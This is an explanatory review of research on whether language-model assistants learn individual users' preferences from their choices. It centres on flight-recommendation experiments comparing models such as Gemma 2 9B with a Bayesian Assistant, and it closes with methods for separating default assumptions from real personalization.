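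Qiu and colleagues found that Gemma 2 9B did no better on the flight task before it was trained to follow instructions, so that training can't be the only cause of its poor results. Kireyev found that models from the same company were no more alike in their preferences for hotel brands than models from different companies. Within the GPT-5.4 family, the value of an extra review point was $107 for the largest model and $500 for the smallest. A company's general approach to training therefore doesn't reveal what a particular model will assume.

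## The flight experiments with simulated users and with real people

Qiu and colleagues ran the flight task with 624 simulated users, whose tastes were evenly balanced, and with 500 real people, most of whom wanted much the same things. Models that had done little better than guessing with the simulated users recommended flights to the real people fairly accurately, even before receiving any feedback.

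### Accuracy with simulated users

Every model went through three series of five rounds with each simulated user. The table shows each model's accuracy on the held-out options, where guessing scores 33%. The number at the end of some model names is the model's size in billions of parameters, the values that training adjusts.

| Assistant | After one round | After five rounds | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
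| Gemma 2 9B | 37% | 37% | 0 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 37% | 40% | 3 |
| Llama 3 8B | 36% | 38% | 2 |
| Llama 3 70B | 45% | 58% | 13 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 37% | 37% | 0 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 42% | 49% | 7 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 40% | 42% | 2 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | 51% | 6 |
| Human assistants | 39% | 47% | 8 |
| Bayesian Assistant | 58% | 81% | 23 |

The Bayesian Assistant starts by guessing, with an accuracy of about 33%. Seeing one of the user's choices raises its accuracy to 58%, and seeing four more raises it to 81%. Half of the models gained two percentage points or less from those four extra choices. Llama 3 70B was the clear exception, gaining 13 points, more than half of the Bayesian Assistant's gain, but its final score was only as high as the Bayesian Assistant's score after one round.

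The first column also matters, because a model could learn from the user's first choice and then stop learning. The models that scored 36% or 37% show little sign of learning even from that choice, since a fixed rule can score about the same with these users. Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3 70B scored 45% after one round. A fixed rule would probably not score that high, so both models had probably made some use of the first choice.

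In each of the three model families tested at two sizes, the larger model improved more. The model that Qiu and colleagues call Llama 3 70B is Llama 3.3, while their Llama 3 8B is the older Llama 3.1, so the newer release may account for part of the difference in improvement between the two Llama models.

In *BayesBench*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) tested seven Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models with between 3 and 70 billion parameters, and also found that size helps. In one task, a model saw 50 film ratings from an unknown user, one after another, and had to work out which of four types of viewer the user was. The researchers replaced film titles and genres with neutral labels so that the model couldn't use what it knew about popular films. Larger models identified the type of viewer more accurately, but this didn't reliably help them predict how the user would rate another film.

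Van Steenkiste and Linzen describe the flight results as limitations of "particular LLMs". The table supports that wording, since the smallest models hardly learned at all but Llama 3 70B learned more.

### People in the assistant's place

Qiu and colleagues recruited 720 people online to play the assistant and assigned 15 of them to each of 48 simulated users. The participants saw the flights in the same format as the models did, made a recommendation, learned whether it was right, and then rated what they thought the user's preferences were. After the fifth round, they did an easy extra round in which the flights differed in only one feature, and the researchers excluded anyone who failed it.

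The human scores in the table are less precise than the models' because they come from the recommendations people made during the rounds, whereas the models were tested on 100 held-out option sets after each round. A person's fifth recommendation also drew on only four earlier choices. The improvement from the first round to the fifth was still larger than chance would be likely to produce (p = 0.002). When the researchers calculated recommendations from people's ratings of the user's preferences and tested them on held-out options, accuracy rose steadily from round to round.

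Qiu and colleagues observed that human assistants also tended to use simple rules when they had little evidence. Their example is a user who strongly prefers early departures, weakly prefers short flights, and doesn't care about stops or price. The table shows three rounds with this user and how many of the 15 people recommended each flight.

| Round | Departure | Duration | Stops | Price | User took it | People who recommended it |
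|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5:12 PM | 30 min | 1 | $190 | Yes | 10 |
| 1 | 3:36 PM | 12 h 12 min | 2 | $460 | | 4 |
| 1 | 10:00 PM | 10 h 15 min | 2 | $640 | | 1 |
| 2 | 6:48 PM | 4 h 24 min | 1 | $370 | | 6 |
| 2 | 7:36 AM | 16 h 6 min | 1 | $100 | Yes | 5 |
| 2 | 10:00 PM | 20 h | 0 | $550 | | 4 |
| 3 | 10:00 PM | 30 min | 1 | $280 | | 9 |
| 3 | 8:24 PM | 30 min | 0 | $910 | | 0 |
| 3 | 6:00 AM | 8 h 18 min | 0 | $370 | Yes | 6 |

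According to Qiu and colleagues, most people always chose the cheapest flight. That fits the choices in the first and third rounds, but in the second round only five people chose the cheapest flight, at $100, and six chose the shortest one. The cheapest flight was also the shortest in the first round and tied for shortest in the third, so a preference for short flights explains the choices at least as well.

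By the third round, the cheapest flight was also a reasonable inference, because the user had chosen the cheapest flight twice, as someone who cared only about price would. The first round is better evidence of a default, because ten of the 15 people agreed on the same flight before they knew anything about the user.

If each feature varies independently, the cheapest flight is also the quickest in about a third of the task's option sets. In those sets, an assistant that assumes everyone wants low prices recommends the same flight as one that assumes everyone is in a hurry.

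### Recorded choices from 500 people

In the second experiment, 500 online participants acted as the user. They first rated their own preferences on the four features from 1 to 5. Then they chose one of three flights in each of five rounds, with at least 30 seconds to think before each choice. The instructions were to follow the preferences they had stated.

The researchers prepared 50 lists of flights, and ten people worked through each. The models then received the recorded choices round by round, once in the original order and three times in a shuffled order, for a total of 2,000 interactions. Shuffling ensured that the choices people made as they got tired didn't always come last. Because the participants had already chosen, the models' recommendations couldn't influence them.

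This experiment used the smaller original models, Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. They had scored between 36% and 38% with simulated users. With real people, they did well from the start but did not improve. The Bayesian Assistant improved over the rounds with the same people, so the people's choices contained information that an assistant could use.

The original models were already well above chance when they had no history, so their early accuracy can't have come from learning about the individual user. Qiu and colleagues concluded that people's preferences are predictable enough for assumptions about typical preferences to work. Most participants had said they preferred cheaper flights.

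### Testing the effect of shared tastes

Unlike the simulated users, the people in the second experiment had tastes similar to one another's and didn't always choose consistently. To separate these factors, Qiu and colleagues went back to the simulated users, who never make mistakes, and kept only those whose reward functions matched at least one participant's ratings. The original Gemma 2 9B scored about 60% with this group, which was close to its score with real people. It scored 37% with all 624 simulated users.

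The higher score came from removing users with tastes that no participant had reported. The model and the way users choose were the same for both results.

Suppose an assistant always assumes that the user wants a cheap, short flight with few stops, and weights the three features equally. By a rough calculation, it will be right every time for a user with exactly those preferences, just over half the time for a user who cares only about a low price, and about one time in six for a user who cares only about a high price. It makes mistakes for the user who wants a low price because the other two features sometimes lead it to a more expensive flight. Removing users who care only about a high price raises the assistant's average accuracy, even though it has learned nothing.

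The check probably understates the advantage of shared tastes in one respect. It keeps a simulated user if at least one participant reported the same preferences, so it gives a combination that one person reported the same weight as one that twenty people reported. Common tastes would make up a larger share of a real population, and a model's assumptions are most likely to fit those tastes.

The check shows that Gemma's recommendations fit common tastes, but it doesn't identify the assumption that Gemma uses. Gemma's stated prior, which is nearly neutral on price, only partly supports the idea that the model relies on typical preferences. Gemma may favour cheap flights despite its stated prior, or it may favour short flights or few stops, which many participants could also have wanted. Either possibility would explain why its recommendations fit common tastes.

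### The users who receive poor recommendations

Gemma's higher score with common tastes has a cost elsewhere. Its average over all 624 users is 37%, so the more users there are in the group with about 60%, the lower its score must be for the rest. If the group contained 156 users, a quarter of the total, the others would average

(0.37 − 0.25 × 0.60) ÷ 0.75 = 29%

This is worse than guessing. The others fall below one third once the group has more than about 90 members, and 500 people could easily have stated more than 90 different combinations.

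Qiu and colleagues examined the losses directly with a regression, which fits a straight line through the results for individual users. For each simulated user, they measured how far the user's weights θ lay from μ (mu), the average weights in Gemma's stated prior:

d = √[(θ₁ − μ₁)² + (θ₂ − μ₂)² + (θ₃ − μ₃)² + (θ₄ − μ₄)²]

The researchers first rescaled the weights so that users with proportional weights, who rank flights identically, counted as the same. The line relating distance to accuracy after five rounds had a slope of −10.46 percentage points per unit of distance for the original Gemma 2 9B and 1.01 for the Bayesian Assistant, whose distances the researchers measured from its own uniform prior.

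An invented example shows how to interpret the first number. Suppose Gemma's average weight is −0.4 on stops and zero on everything else. A user who cares only about avoiding stops has a weight of −1 on stops and is 0.6 units from Gemma's average. A user who cares only about having many stops has a weight of 1 and is 1.4 units away. The line predicts a difference in accuracy of 0.8 × 10.46 = 8.4 points between them. Two users who care only about price, one preferring cheap flights and the other expensive ones, are both √(1 + 0.16) = 1.08 units away, so the line predicts the same accuracy for both and can't show whether Gemma serves one of them better.

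The Bayesian Assistant's slope doesn't show whether it treats unusual users differently from typical ones. The average weights in its prior are all zero, so a user's distance from them depends only on whether the user cares about one feature or several. The balance of the population is a better reason to think that the Bayesian Assistant treats unusual users fairly. Reversing the price scale turns a user who likes low prices into one who likes high prices, and the uniform prior gives both the same probability, so the Bayesian Assistant must be equally accurate for both on average.

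At the start, accuracy varied widely between users for the Bayesian Assistant and for the two original models in this comparison, Gemma 2 9B and Gemini 1.5 Pro. With more feedback, the variation shrank for the Bayesian Assistant but stayed about the same for the original models, which suggests that feedback did little to improve their accuracy for the users they served badly.

### How consistently people chose

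The participants' choices were hard to predict even from their stated preferences. Qiu and colleagues converted each person's ratings into a reward function and calculated which flight scored highest. People chose that flight 60% of the time, compared with 33.3% for random choices.

An assistant that followed everyone's questionnaire exactly would therefore have been right 60% of the time. The original Gemma did about as well without reading any questionnaires. Its flat learning curve with people is thus weaker evidence that it failed to learn than its flat curve with simulated users, where the Bayesian Assistant showed that 81% accuracy was possible.

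The 60% figure isn't a strict upper limit, because it reflects the limits of the questionnaire as well as careless choices. Someone might give price and duration the same rating but refuse to add ten hours to a trip to save $50. The reward function also weights each extra hour equally, which may not match how people feel about a sixteen-hour flight. Choices that seem to contradict a person's ratings may follow a regular pattern that the ratings can't express, and an assistant that learned from the choices could in principle do better than 60%.

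People also differed in how consistently their choices matched their ratings. If everyone had a 60% chance of matching their ratings in each round, about 34% of participants would have done so in at least four of the five rounds, but 40.4% did. All the assistants were more accurate for this more consistent group. The Gemma model trained to imitate the Bayesian Assistant also had a larger advantage over the original Gemma in this group.

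Inconsistent choices especially hurt the Bayesian Assistant because it permanently rules out any reward function that even one choice contradicts. If each choice has a 60% chance of matching the participant's stated reward function, the chance that the assistant has not ruled out that function after five rounds is 0.6⁵, or about 8%. This helps explain why the Bayesian Assistant did much worse with people than with simulated users.

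### Accuracy that fell with more feedback

Qiu and colleagues ran another test that kept the participants' real choices as feedback but removed the inconsistency from the scoring. They gave the models 100 random sets of flights that the participants had never seen, and counted a recommendation as correct if it was the flight that the participant's stated preferences favoured.

Before any feedback, the original Gemma 2 9B was the most accurate assistant tested, ahead of the Bayesian Assistant and both fine-tuned versions of Gemma. Its accuracy fell as it received more feedback. Qiu and colleagues attribute its initial accuracy to a prior that suited the human participants, and the decline to its limited ability to use feedback.

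The decline shows that Gemma was not following a strictly fixed rule, because such a rule's score would have stayed the same. Feedback changed Gemma's recommendations, but on balance it moved them further from what people had said they wanted.

The feedback may be part of the problem, since four in ten of the choices contradicted the ratings that determined the right answers. Those choices could mislead an assistant that treated every choice as reliable. But the version of Gemma trained to imitate the Bayesian Assistant received the same choices and did best on this test, so the choices did contain useful information about individual people.

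This test also shows that comparing assistants at a single moment can be misleading. A company that tested the four assistants only on new customers would have chosen the original Gemma, the one whose recommendations got worse as it received more information about each customer.

### The age of the models and later tests

The eight models date from 2024 and the first half of 2025. Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4.1 Mini were among the leading models when Qiu and colleagues wrote their paper, but no developer would present any of the eight as its best model at the end of 2026. Qiu and colleagues had already reported in a 2024 workshop paper that the accuracy of the Gemma 2 models stayed constant as they received more information.

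No later study appears to have repeated the five-round test with current models. Tsvilodub and colleagues used the task again in October 2026, but with the same versions of Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. They measured how often a model agreed with the Bayesian Assistant's recommendation rather than with the user's choice. The original Gemma agreed with it about as often as chance, and this did not change when the researchers reordered the user's earlier choices or replaced one or three of them with random ones.

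This result confirms the earlier finding for Gemma but doesn't show whether it holds for newer models. Llama 3 70B had already improved considerably with feedback, and models have become much more capable since then, so the smaller models' scores are a poor guide to how today's best assistants would do on the task.

*HorizonBench* (2026) used a different task but gives some indication of whether the problem persists. It tested 25 models, including several from OpenAI and Google's Gemini family, on preferences that change over time. All 25 were less accurate on preferences that had changed than on those that had stayed the same. When they answered wrongly, they chose the user's outdated preference 29.2% of the time on average, compared with the 25% expected if their errors had been spread evenly over the wrong answers.

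However, accuracy was low for both changed and unchanged preferences, and the average gap between them was only 2.7 percentage points. Ten models scored below the 20% expected from random guessing. Much of the difficulty must therefore have come from something other than updating, such as finding the relevant information in a long record. The outdated answers also reflect earlier information about this user, whereas Gemma's assumptions about flights were in place before it had any information about the user.

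*Agentic-Priors*, also from October 2026, comes closer to the flight task because its evidence consists of people's choices. It compared two ways of using a language model on seven datasets, on subjects such as cars, beer and banking. One method asked the language model for a prior and then updated it with a separate Bayesian program. The other gave the user's choices directly to the language model and had it predict the next one. On four datasets, the language model working alone fell further behind the Bayesian method as choices accumulated, by up to 17 points. On the other three, it started lower but improved about as fast.

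## Why feedback does not change the recommendation

Suppose the traveller from the opening exchange has taken the late, expensive flight several times, and the assistant still recommends the cheapest one. The assistant may not have inferred that the traveller likes late departures, or it may have inferred this but not used it. It may also be unable to turn the preference into a choice by weighing a late departure against an extra stop and a higher price. Tsvilodub and colleagues point out that a wrong recommendation can come from a wrong belief or from misusing a correct one, and that the recommendation alone doesn't show which.

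Qiu and colleagues ran several tests that help to separate these failures, most of them on the original Gemma 2 9B.

### What models say about the user and what they recommend

Belief-based predictions follow from the model's ratings of the user's preferences. If they are more accurate than direct predictions, the model can provide information about the user that its recommendations don't reflect. The table shows the accuracy of both methods after five rounds and how often they led to the same flight.

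| Assistant | Direct prediction | Belief-based prediction | Same flight from both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 37% | 48% | 46% |
| Llama 3 8B | 38% | 47% | 32% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 37% | 34% | 21% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 42% | 50% | 44% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 51% | 57% | 53% |
| Human assistants | 47% | 45% | 42% |

Gemma learned something from the user's choices, since its ratings scored 48% and ratings that never changed would score only slightly above one third with these users. But the Bayesian Assistant reached 81% from the same choices. By this measure, Gemma loses 33 points because its ratings are poor and another 11 because its recommendations are worse than its ratings. This split is approximate because asking Gemma differently might produce better ratings.

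Gemma's ratings pointed to the right flight while its recommendation was wrong in at least 11% and at most about a third of the held-out option sets. The lower bound is the difference between the accuracy of the ratings (48%) and that of the recommendations (37%). The upper bound follows from this difference and the 54% of sets in which the two methods disagreed, since at most one of them can be right when they disagree.

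Qwen's ratings were no better than guessing, so there is no sign that it inferred preferences and then ignored them. Its ratings and recommendations agreed less often than the one time in three expected from unrelated guesses, which suggests that they were biased toward different options. People's ratings and recommendations also disagreed more than half the time, so the mismatch isn't unique to language models.

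Two sample conversations from the appendix show how inference can go wrong. In one, the traveller has just turned down the $370 flight for the $730 one. The model then gives a 70% probability that the traveller strongly prefers cheaper flights, 10% to a weak preference for them, 15% to no preference and 5% to a weak preference for expensive flights. The average weight on price is

0.70 × (−1) + 0.10 × (−0.5) + 0.15 × 0 + 0.05 × 0.5 = −0.725

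After the same choice, the Bayesian Assistant's average weight on price is 0.14.

In the other conversation, the traveller takes the 2:00 PM flight, the earliest of the three. Before this choice, the model assigned a 97.6% probability to the traveller having no preference about departure time. Afterwards, it assigns 93.2% to a weak preference for late departures, which is a large change in the wrong direction.

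Qiu and colleagues also followed one simulated user whose tastes differed greatly from Gemma's prior. The Bayesian Assistant's estimates gradually moved towards the user's true preferences, but Gemma kept giving high probabilities to preferences that the user's choices had already contradicted.

### Changing what the model sees

Gemma might have done badly because of the way the researchers presented the task. They therefore varied the conversation and measured accuracy again:

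| Change to the test | Direct prediction | Belief-based prediction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | 48% |
| Bayesian Assistant's conclusions added in words | 38% | 62% |
| Gemma's own ratings added in words | 38% | 53% |
| Instruction to reason step by step | 39% | 46% |
| Earlier recommendations all correct | 36% | 39% |
| Flight features given as numbers from 0 to 1 | 36% | 39% |
| Thirty rounds instead of five | 37% | 43% |
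| Gemma before instruction training | 36% | 36% |

Gemma's direct accuracy stayed between 36% and 39% throughout. Its recommendations hardly improved even when the conversation included the Bayesian Assistant's conclusions. These listed the probability of each of the five ratings for each feature, so Gemma no longer had to infer anything from the user's choices.

Gemma did not even repeat the conclusions accurately. If it had copied the percentages into its own ratings, its belief-based accuracy should have matched the Bayesian Assistant's 81%, but it was only 62%. The way the researchers measured the ratings may explain part of the gap. They read them from the model's next-word probabilities, and a model that simply names the most likely rating will put nearly all its probability on that number, which loses the information about the other ratings.

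To turn these conclusions into a recommendation, the model has to reduce twenty percentages to four average weights, multiply them by the features of three flights, and compare the totals. In this test, Gemma had to name a flight without writing out any of these steps. The instruction to reason step by step let it write them out, but then it had to infer the preferences itself. None of the variations combined the Bayesian Assistant's conclusions with step-by-step reasoning, so the experiments don't show whether Gemma could have done the arithmetic by writing out the steps.

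The larger models that Reusens and colleagues tested had less trouble with simpler preferences. They nearly always chose the cheaper hotel room for a student on a tight budget. Gemma may fail at weighing four uncertain preferences, which is harder than following one plain preference.

If Gemma can't use preferences that the conversation spells out, that is enough to explain the gap between its ratings and its recommendations. There is therefore good evidence that Gemma is poor at inferring preferences and poor at turning them into recommendations, but less evidence that it knows what the user wants and disregards it. Tsvilodub and colleagues also found no trace of beliefs about the user in the original Gemma's internal states. To the extent that Gemma works out a user's preferences, it may do so only when someone asks about them.

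The other variations rule out some simpler explanations. Giving the features as numbers didn't help, so the problem wasn't in reading times and prices. Replacing Gemma's earlier mistakes with correct recommendations didn't help either. The researchers also tested the version without instruction training in this corrected format, so its scores are best compared with the 36% and 39% in that row.

After thirty rounds of feedback instead of five, Gemma's recommendations were no better and its ratings were slightly worse, which suggests that the problem isn't slow learning. The result is also evidence against a strong prior as the cause, because thirty choices should have overcome it. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that other prompts might work better, but conclude that prompting alone is unlikely to improve the results much.

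### More informative choices

If the flights on offer happened to reveal little about the user, even a good learner would improve slowly. Qiu and colleagues measured how much a choice reveals by its information gain:

g = log q(θ\*|O, o\*) − log q(θ\*)

Here θ\* stands for the user's true weights, O for the flights on offer, o\* for the flight the user took, and q for the probability an assistant gives to θ\*. The gain is the increase in log q after the user's choice. It is negative if the choice leaves the assistant less confident in θ\*.

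Consider two flights that differ only in price, one at $280 and one at $820. The user takes the cheaper one. For the Bayesian Assistant, this leaves the 250 users who prefer cheaper flights, so the probability of the true user rises from 1/624 to 1/250. With natural logarithms,

g = log(1/250) − log(1/624) = log(624/250) = 0.91

The Assistant's average weight on price moves from 0 to −0.75, and it learns nothing about the other features. Suppose instead that the cheaper flight is also shorter, by an equal step on the scale from 0 to 1. The same choice again leaves 250 users, with a gain of 0.91, but it doesn't show whether price or duration was the reason. The Assistant's average weight on each becomes −0.5. A pair that differs in one feature therefore gives clearer evidence about that feature, though it isn't always more informative overall.

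The gain also depends on what the assistant already knows. The first choice by the traveller in the opening example reduced the list from 624 users to 149, a gain of 1.43. The next reduced it to 109, a gain of only 0.31.

The researchers drew 5,000 candidate option sets at random and selected those that would give the Bayesian Assistant a chosen amount of information. The average information gain per round ranged from about 0.2 to 1.2. At 1.2, five choices raise the probability that the Bayesian Assistant assigns to the true user from 1/624 to about 65%, and its recommendations became almost perfect. The original Gemma did no better after highly informative choices than after uninformative ones.

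Qiu and colleagues then calculated the gain from Gemma's own ratings and found that it was only weakly related to the Bayesian Assistant's gain from the same choices. Gemma therefore failed to use much of the evidence even before making a recommendation. A company that showed customers carefully chosen flights to learn their preferences would benefit little if its assistant used the original Gemma.

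### Learning from examples in the prompt

Language models can often pick up a pattern from a few examples in the prompt without further training. The flight results seem to conflict with this well-known ability, which is called in-context learning. Researchers disagree about how closely in-context learning follows Bayes' rule.

Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025), in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, studied coin flips with small open models, including Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. Before seeing any flips, every model favoured heads. Telling a model that the coin was biased had little effect unless the model had instruction training. Models without it still gave heads a probability of roughly 60% to 80%. Showing the models example flips worked better. Three flips noticeably improved the predictions, although even a hundred did not make them exact. Gupta and colleagues concluded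 that the models update in a broadly Bayesian way and that their errors come mainly from poor priors.

The flight experiments also suggest that stating a fact in the prompt may change little, but because of faulty updating as well as the prior. The difference between the tasks probably explains much of this. A model can predict a biased coin's flips by repeating the proportion of heads it has seen. Copying previous answers doesn't help in the flight task, because the model has to infer hidden preferences from choices between combinations of features and then apply them to flights it has never seen.

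The coin experiments also suggest that models may forget evidence. Gupta and colleagues gave models a sequence of 100 flips in which the coin changed halfway from 75% heads to 25%. They then fitted a Bayesian learner that multiplies the weight of all earlier flips by a factor γ (gamma) whenever a new one arrives. A learner with γ = 1 forgets nothing. For the instruction-trained Llama 3.1 8B, the best fit was 0.47, so a flip counted for only about 5% of its original weight after four more:

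0.47⁴ ≈ 0.05

Qiu and colleagues used the same Llama model. If it discounted flight choices at this rate, five choices would count for less than two fully remembered ones, and its accuracy would soon level off. But some forgetting made sense for the coin, which changed during the sequence, whereas the flight prompt says that the user's preferences stay the same. Forgetting also can't explain why Llama learned so little from the first choice.

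Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, applied a stricter test to older models, including Llama 2 7B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Someone who has seen 50 flips of a coin should give the 51st and the 100th flip the same probability of heads. If a model invents flips 51 to 99 and then predicts the 100th, its average prediction over many runs should match its original prediction for the 51st, because invented flips contain no new information about the coin. This requirement is called the martingale property, and a learner that breaks it isn't following Bayes' rule.

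After 50 real coin flips, most of the models met the Bayesian standard when they generated 25 more, with GPT-4 as the main exception. Their predictions drifted from that standard more often when they generated 100. Most also clearly failed to meet it when the data were numbers drawn from a bell curve. As the number of real flips grew, the uncertainty of Llama 2 7B and GPT-3.5 fell more slowly than a Bayesian learner's would.

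Falck and colleagues rejected the idea that in-context learning is Bayesian, while Gupta and colleagues found it broadly Bayesian. These results conflict less than they seem to, because a model can roughly follow Bayesian updating and still fail an exact test of it. The original Gemma has a more basic problem than either paper describes, because its flight recommendations to simulated users didn't improve at all.

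### Models trained to reason

The models in the flight experiments answered almost immediately, except when the prompt told them to reason. Many newer models learn in training to write out long reasoning before they answer, and studies from 2026 suggest that this greatly affects how well they use evidence.

Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models*, tested this with a game. One of four buttons is biased and shows red 90% of the time, while the other three show red half the time. The player presses buttons for 2 to 15 rounds, then says which one is biased. The researchers compared models that had to answer with a single letter, models that could write up to 500 tokens (short pieces of text) of reasoning, and models that reasoned at length.

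Going from 2 rounds to 15 raised the success rate by 40 points on average with extended reasoning, by about 11 with short reasoning, and by only about 3 with single-letter answers. The single-letter result resembles the flat learning curves of the smaller models in the flight task. The modest gain with short reasoning may help explain why the step-by-step instruction helped Gemma so little.

Guiomar and colleagues distinguished losses due to pressing the wrong buttons from losses due to drawing the wrong conclusions from the results. Extended reasoning reduced losses from wrong conclusions by 10.9 points, but losses from wrong button presses by only 3.0. The assistant doesn't choose which evidence to gather in the flight task, so the 10.9-point reduction is the relevant one.

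*From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) reached a similar conclusion using guessing games about animals and an invented science of protein classes. Models without reasoning violated Bayes' rule. Modern reasoning models calculated the exact posterior in the simpler protein problems and remained consistent over more than ten pieces of evidence. When they could run code, they came close to the right answer in problems with no exact formula.

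Larger changes in belief are not always better. In Samanta and colleagues' coin task, larger models sometimes moved to a more extreme prediction than the Bayesian answer. An assistant with this fault might decide that a traveller doesn't care about money after they choose one expensive flight.

These studies make it likely that a current reasoning model would use feedback on flights much better than Gemma 2 did, though none of them tested recommendations to a user. The flight prompt also tells the model to work out the user's preferences, an instruction ordinary customers rarely give. Without such an instruction, a model that can infer preferences from past choices may still answer from its assumptions.

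## Tests that separate assumption from inference

Researchers test whether a model's recommendations depend on a good default or on learning from the user. They change one thing at a time, such as the record the model sees or the mix of users, and compare the scores.

### History gain and personal gain

Two quantities capture most of these comparisons:

history gain = accuracy with the user's own history − no-history score

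personal gain = accuracy with the user's own history − accuracy with another person's history

The table applies these tests to the fixed rule and the learner from the two-flight example, in the version where 80% of users always take the cheap flight and 20% always take the fast one.

| Score | Fixed rule | Learner |
|---|---|---|
| No history | 80% | 80% |
| Own history | 80% | 100% |
| Another person's history | 80% | 68% |
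| History gain | 0 points | 20 points |
| Personal gain | 0 points | 32 points |
| Even mix of users, no history | 50% | 50% |
| Even mix of users, own history | 50% | 100% |

With another person's history, the learner recommends whatever suits that person. It is right only when the user and that person are both thrifty or both hurried, which happens in 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of cases, 12 points below its score with no history. A model that uses history should do worse with a stranger's record than with none, because the record can cause it to replace a good default recommendation with a worse one.

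History gain alone doesn't show that a model learned from the user, because examples from anyone may help. Suppose a model using the fixed rule writes a quarter of its answers in a form the scoring program can't read when it has no examples. Its no-history score is 0.75 × 80% = 60%. Any person's record shows it the right form and raises its accuracy to 80%. The history gain is 20 points, as large as the learner's, but the personal gain is zero. A stranger's record can also teach a model what most people in the population want.

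This ambiguity affects published results. *Latent Inter-User Difference Modeling* tested a method for writing text in the manner of individual users.

In a 2025 paper, the quality of the text jumped when the method received one item from the user's history instead of none, and further items added less and less. The paper attributes the jump to information about the user, but one example of anybody's writing might also show a model the usual length and style. Scoring the method with an item from another person's history would separate the two explanations.

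Personal gain can also mislead, because it can be positive even when the user's history has not improved the recommendations. In the example where users take their preferred type of flight 80% of the time, an assistant could recommend the cheap flight at first and then whichever type the user took last. With the user's own history it would be right 68% of the time, the same as with no history. With a stranger's history it would be right 0.68² + 0.32² = 56.5% of the time, so its personal gain would be 11.5 points. An ideal learner that has seen two choices has the same personal gain, but its history gain is 5.8 points rather than zero.

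Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Personalized Modality Weighting Actually Personalized?*, found a similar pattern in video recommenders that set how much each kind of video content counts for each user. On one dataset, a model with these personal weights was 0.69 percentage points less accurate than one that gave everyone the same weights. Swapping the personal weights between users still lowered the model's accuracy by 4.64 points, which on its own would suggest strong personalization. The model had calculated the weights from the same numbers that represented each user's general tastes, and when the researchers separated the two, swapping had almost no effect. They call the swap test necessary but not sufficient, and propose always reporting it alongside a comparison with the best non-personal alternative.

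### The no-history score

For this test, the researcher removes the user's record but keeps the instructions and the held-out options, to measure how accurate the model's default assumptions are on their own. If the score is high, later accuracy at the same level isn't evidence of learning. A high score isn't a fault, since an assistant that starts with a sensible default and then learns serves users better than one that starts by guessing.

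A prompt without past choices may still describe the user. *Agentic-Priors* had a language model state a new user's likely preferences, sometimes giving it details such as age and income. Before the user had made any choices, the resulting recommendations were 5 to 40 points more accurate than those of a program with no such information. But on most of the seven datasets, the model did almost as well when given only a description of the task. A user's profile may therefore add little to the accuracy of recommendations, even when it is in the prompt.

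The measured benefit of a user's history also depends on how the researcher removes it. Romanova, Kiselev and colleagues (2026), in *Not Your Diary, Just Your Topic*, trained a model to assign news articles to 15 categories using six earlier articles from the same user. When they hid the earlier articles from this model, its accuracy fell by 4.8 points. A second model, trained without any history, was only 2.3 points less accurate than the first model with its history. Hiding the history roughly doubled the apparent benefit because the first model had never learned to work without it.

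Some researchers use the no-history score to select test questions. *PRIME* (2025) ran two small models ten times on each question without the user's history, to filter out questions a model could answer from common sense or popularity. This makes a test more sensitive to personalization, but the improvement from adding history on the remaining questions probably overstates how much history would help with ordinary requests.

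### The learning curve on held-out options

A learning curve repeats the comparison after several amounts of feedback, using the same users and held-out options each time. Qiu and colleagues could generate new flights to hold out, but researchers working with records of real choices have to set some of them aside. *Agentic-Priors* held out three of each person's choices and revealed the others one at a time, so that no choice served as both evidence and test. It repeated this with five random arrangements.

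A rising curve shows that the model gets something useful from the feedback, but this could be the answer format or the population's tastes. Plotting a second curve with another person's choices helps to distinguish these from the user's own preferences. In the error-free population, the learner's first curve rises from 80% to 100% and its second falls from 80% to 68%. If both curves rise, the model is learning something that applies to everyone.

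Another way to measure learning is to plot cumulative regret, the running total of what an assistant has lost by not making the best recommendation. As an assistant learns, it loses less in each round and the total levels off. In *Statistical Priors for Implicit Preferences* (2026), regret grew in an almost straight line for language models that received statistics or memories about the user in the prompt. They lost nearly as much in late rounds as in early ones, so the information in the prompt did not make up for the lack of a program fitted to the user's choices.

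### Even mixes and mirror images

A researcher can also remove the default's advantage by testing on an even mix of users, as Qiu and colleagues did with 624 simulated users. In the two-flight example, only the model that learns from the user then scores above 50%.

With three flights, a fixed rule can still score slightly above one third on an even mix. Scoring users in pairs removes this advantage. The researcher shows the assistant the same three flights twice, once for a user and once for a second user with the opposite weights, and counts a success only if both recommendations are right. Except when flights tie, one user's favourite is the other's last choice, so an assistant that recommends the same flight to both scores zero. Random guessing succeeds one time in nine.

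An even mix can make a good assistant look slow to learn. Half of the mirrored users have preferences that are rare in practice, such as preferring long, expensive flights. An assistant with realistic expectations should require more evidence before recommending such flights.

In *Can Large Language Models Understand Preferences in Personalized Recommendation?*, Tan, Zeng and colleagues (2025) grouped real customers who had bought the same product at about the same time, and had models rank them by how much they liked it. To allow for generous and strict reviewers, they subtracted each person's average rating from their rating of the product. Suppose two people give a kettle four stars. If one usually gives 4.6 stars and the other 3.2, their relative ratings are −0.6 and +0.8, so the second person liked it more. Assuming that the kettle is good, or that most people want a cheap one, doesn't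 help a model rank them. However, a model may be better or worse at ranking people than at choosing a product for one of them.

### Accuracy for typical and unusual users

Splitting the results by type of user requires no new recommendations. In the error-free population, the learner's entire gain from user history comes from hurried users. A gain that came only from typical users would be suspicious, because the default should already serve them well. In that case, the model may have learned only the answer format or the common taste from the history.

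The researcher should classify users by something other than the choices used to score the assistant. Suppose users take the type of flight they prefer 80% of the time, and the researcher labels anyone who takes the fast flight in at least three of five rounds as hurried. About 6% of thrifty users will get this label by chance. Because there are four times as many thrifty users as hurried ones, about a fifth of the users labeled hurried will be thrifty. Scoring the assistant on the same five choices would then make the default look worse for this group than it is.

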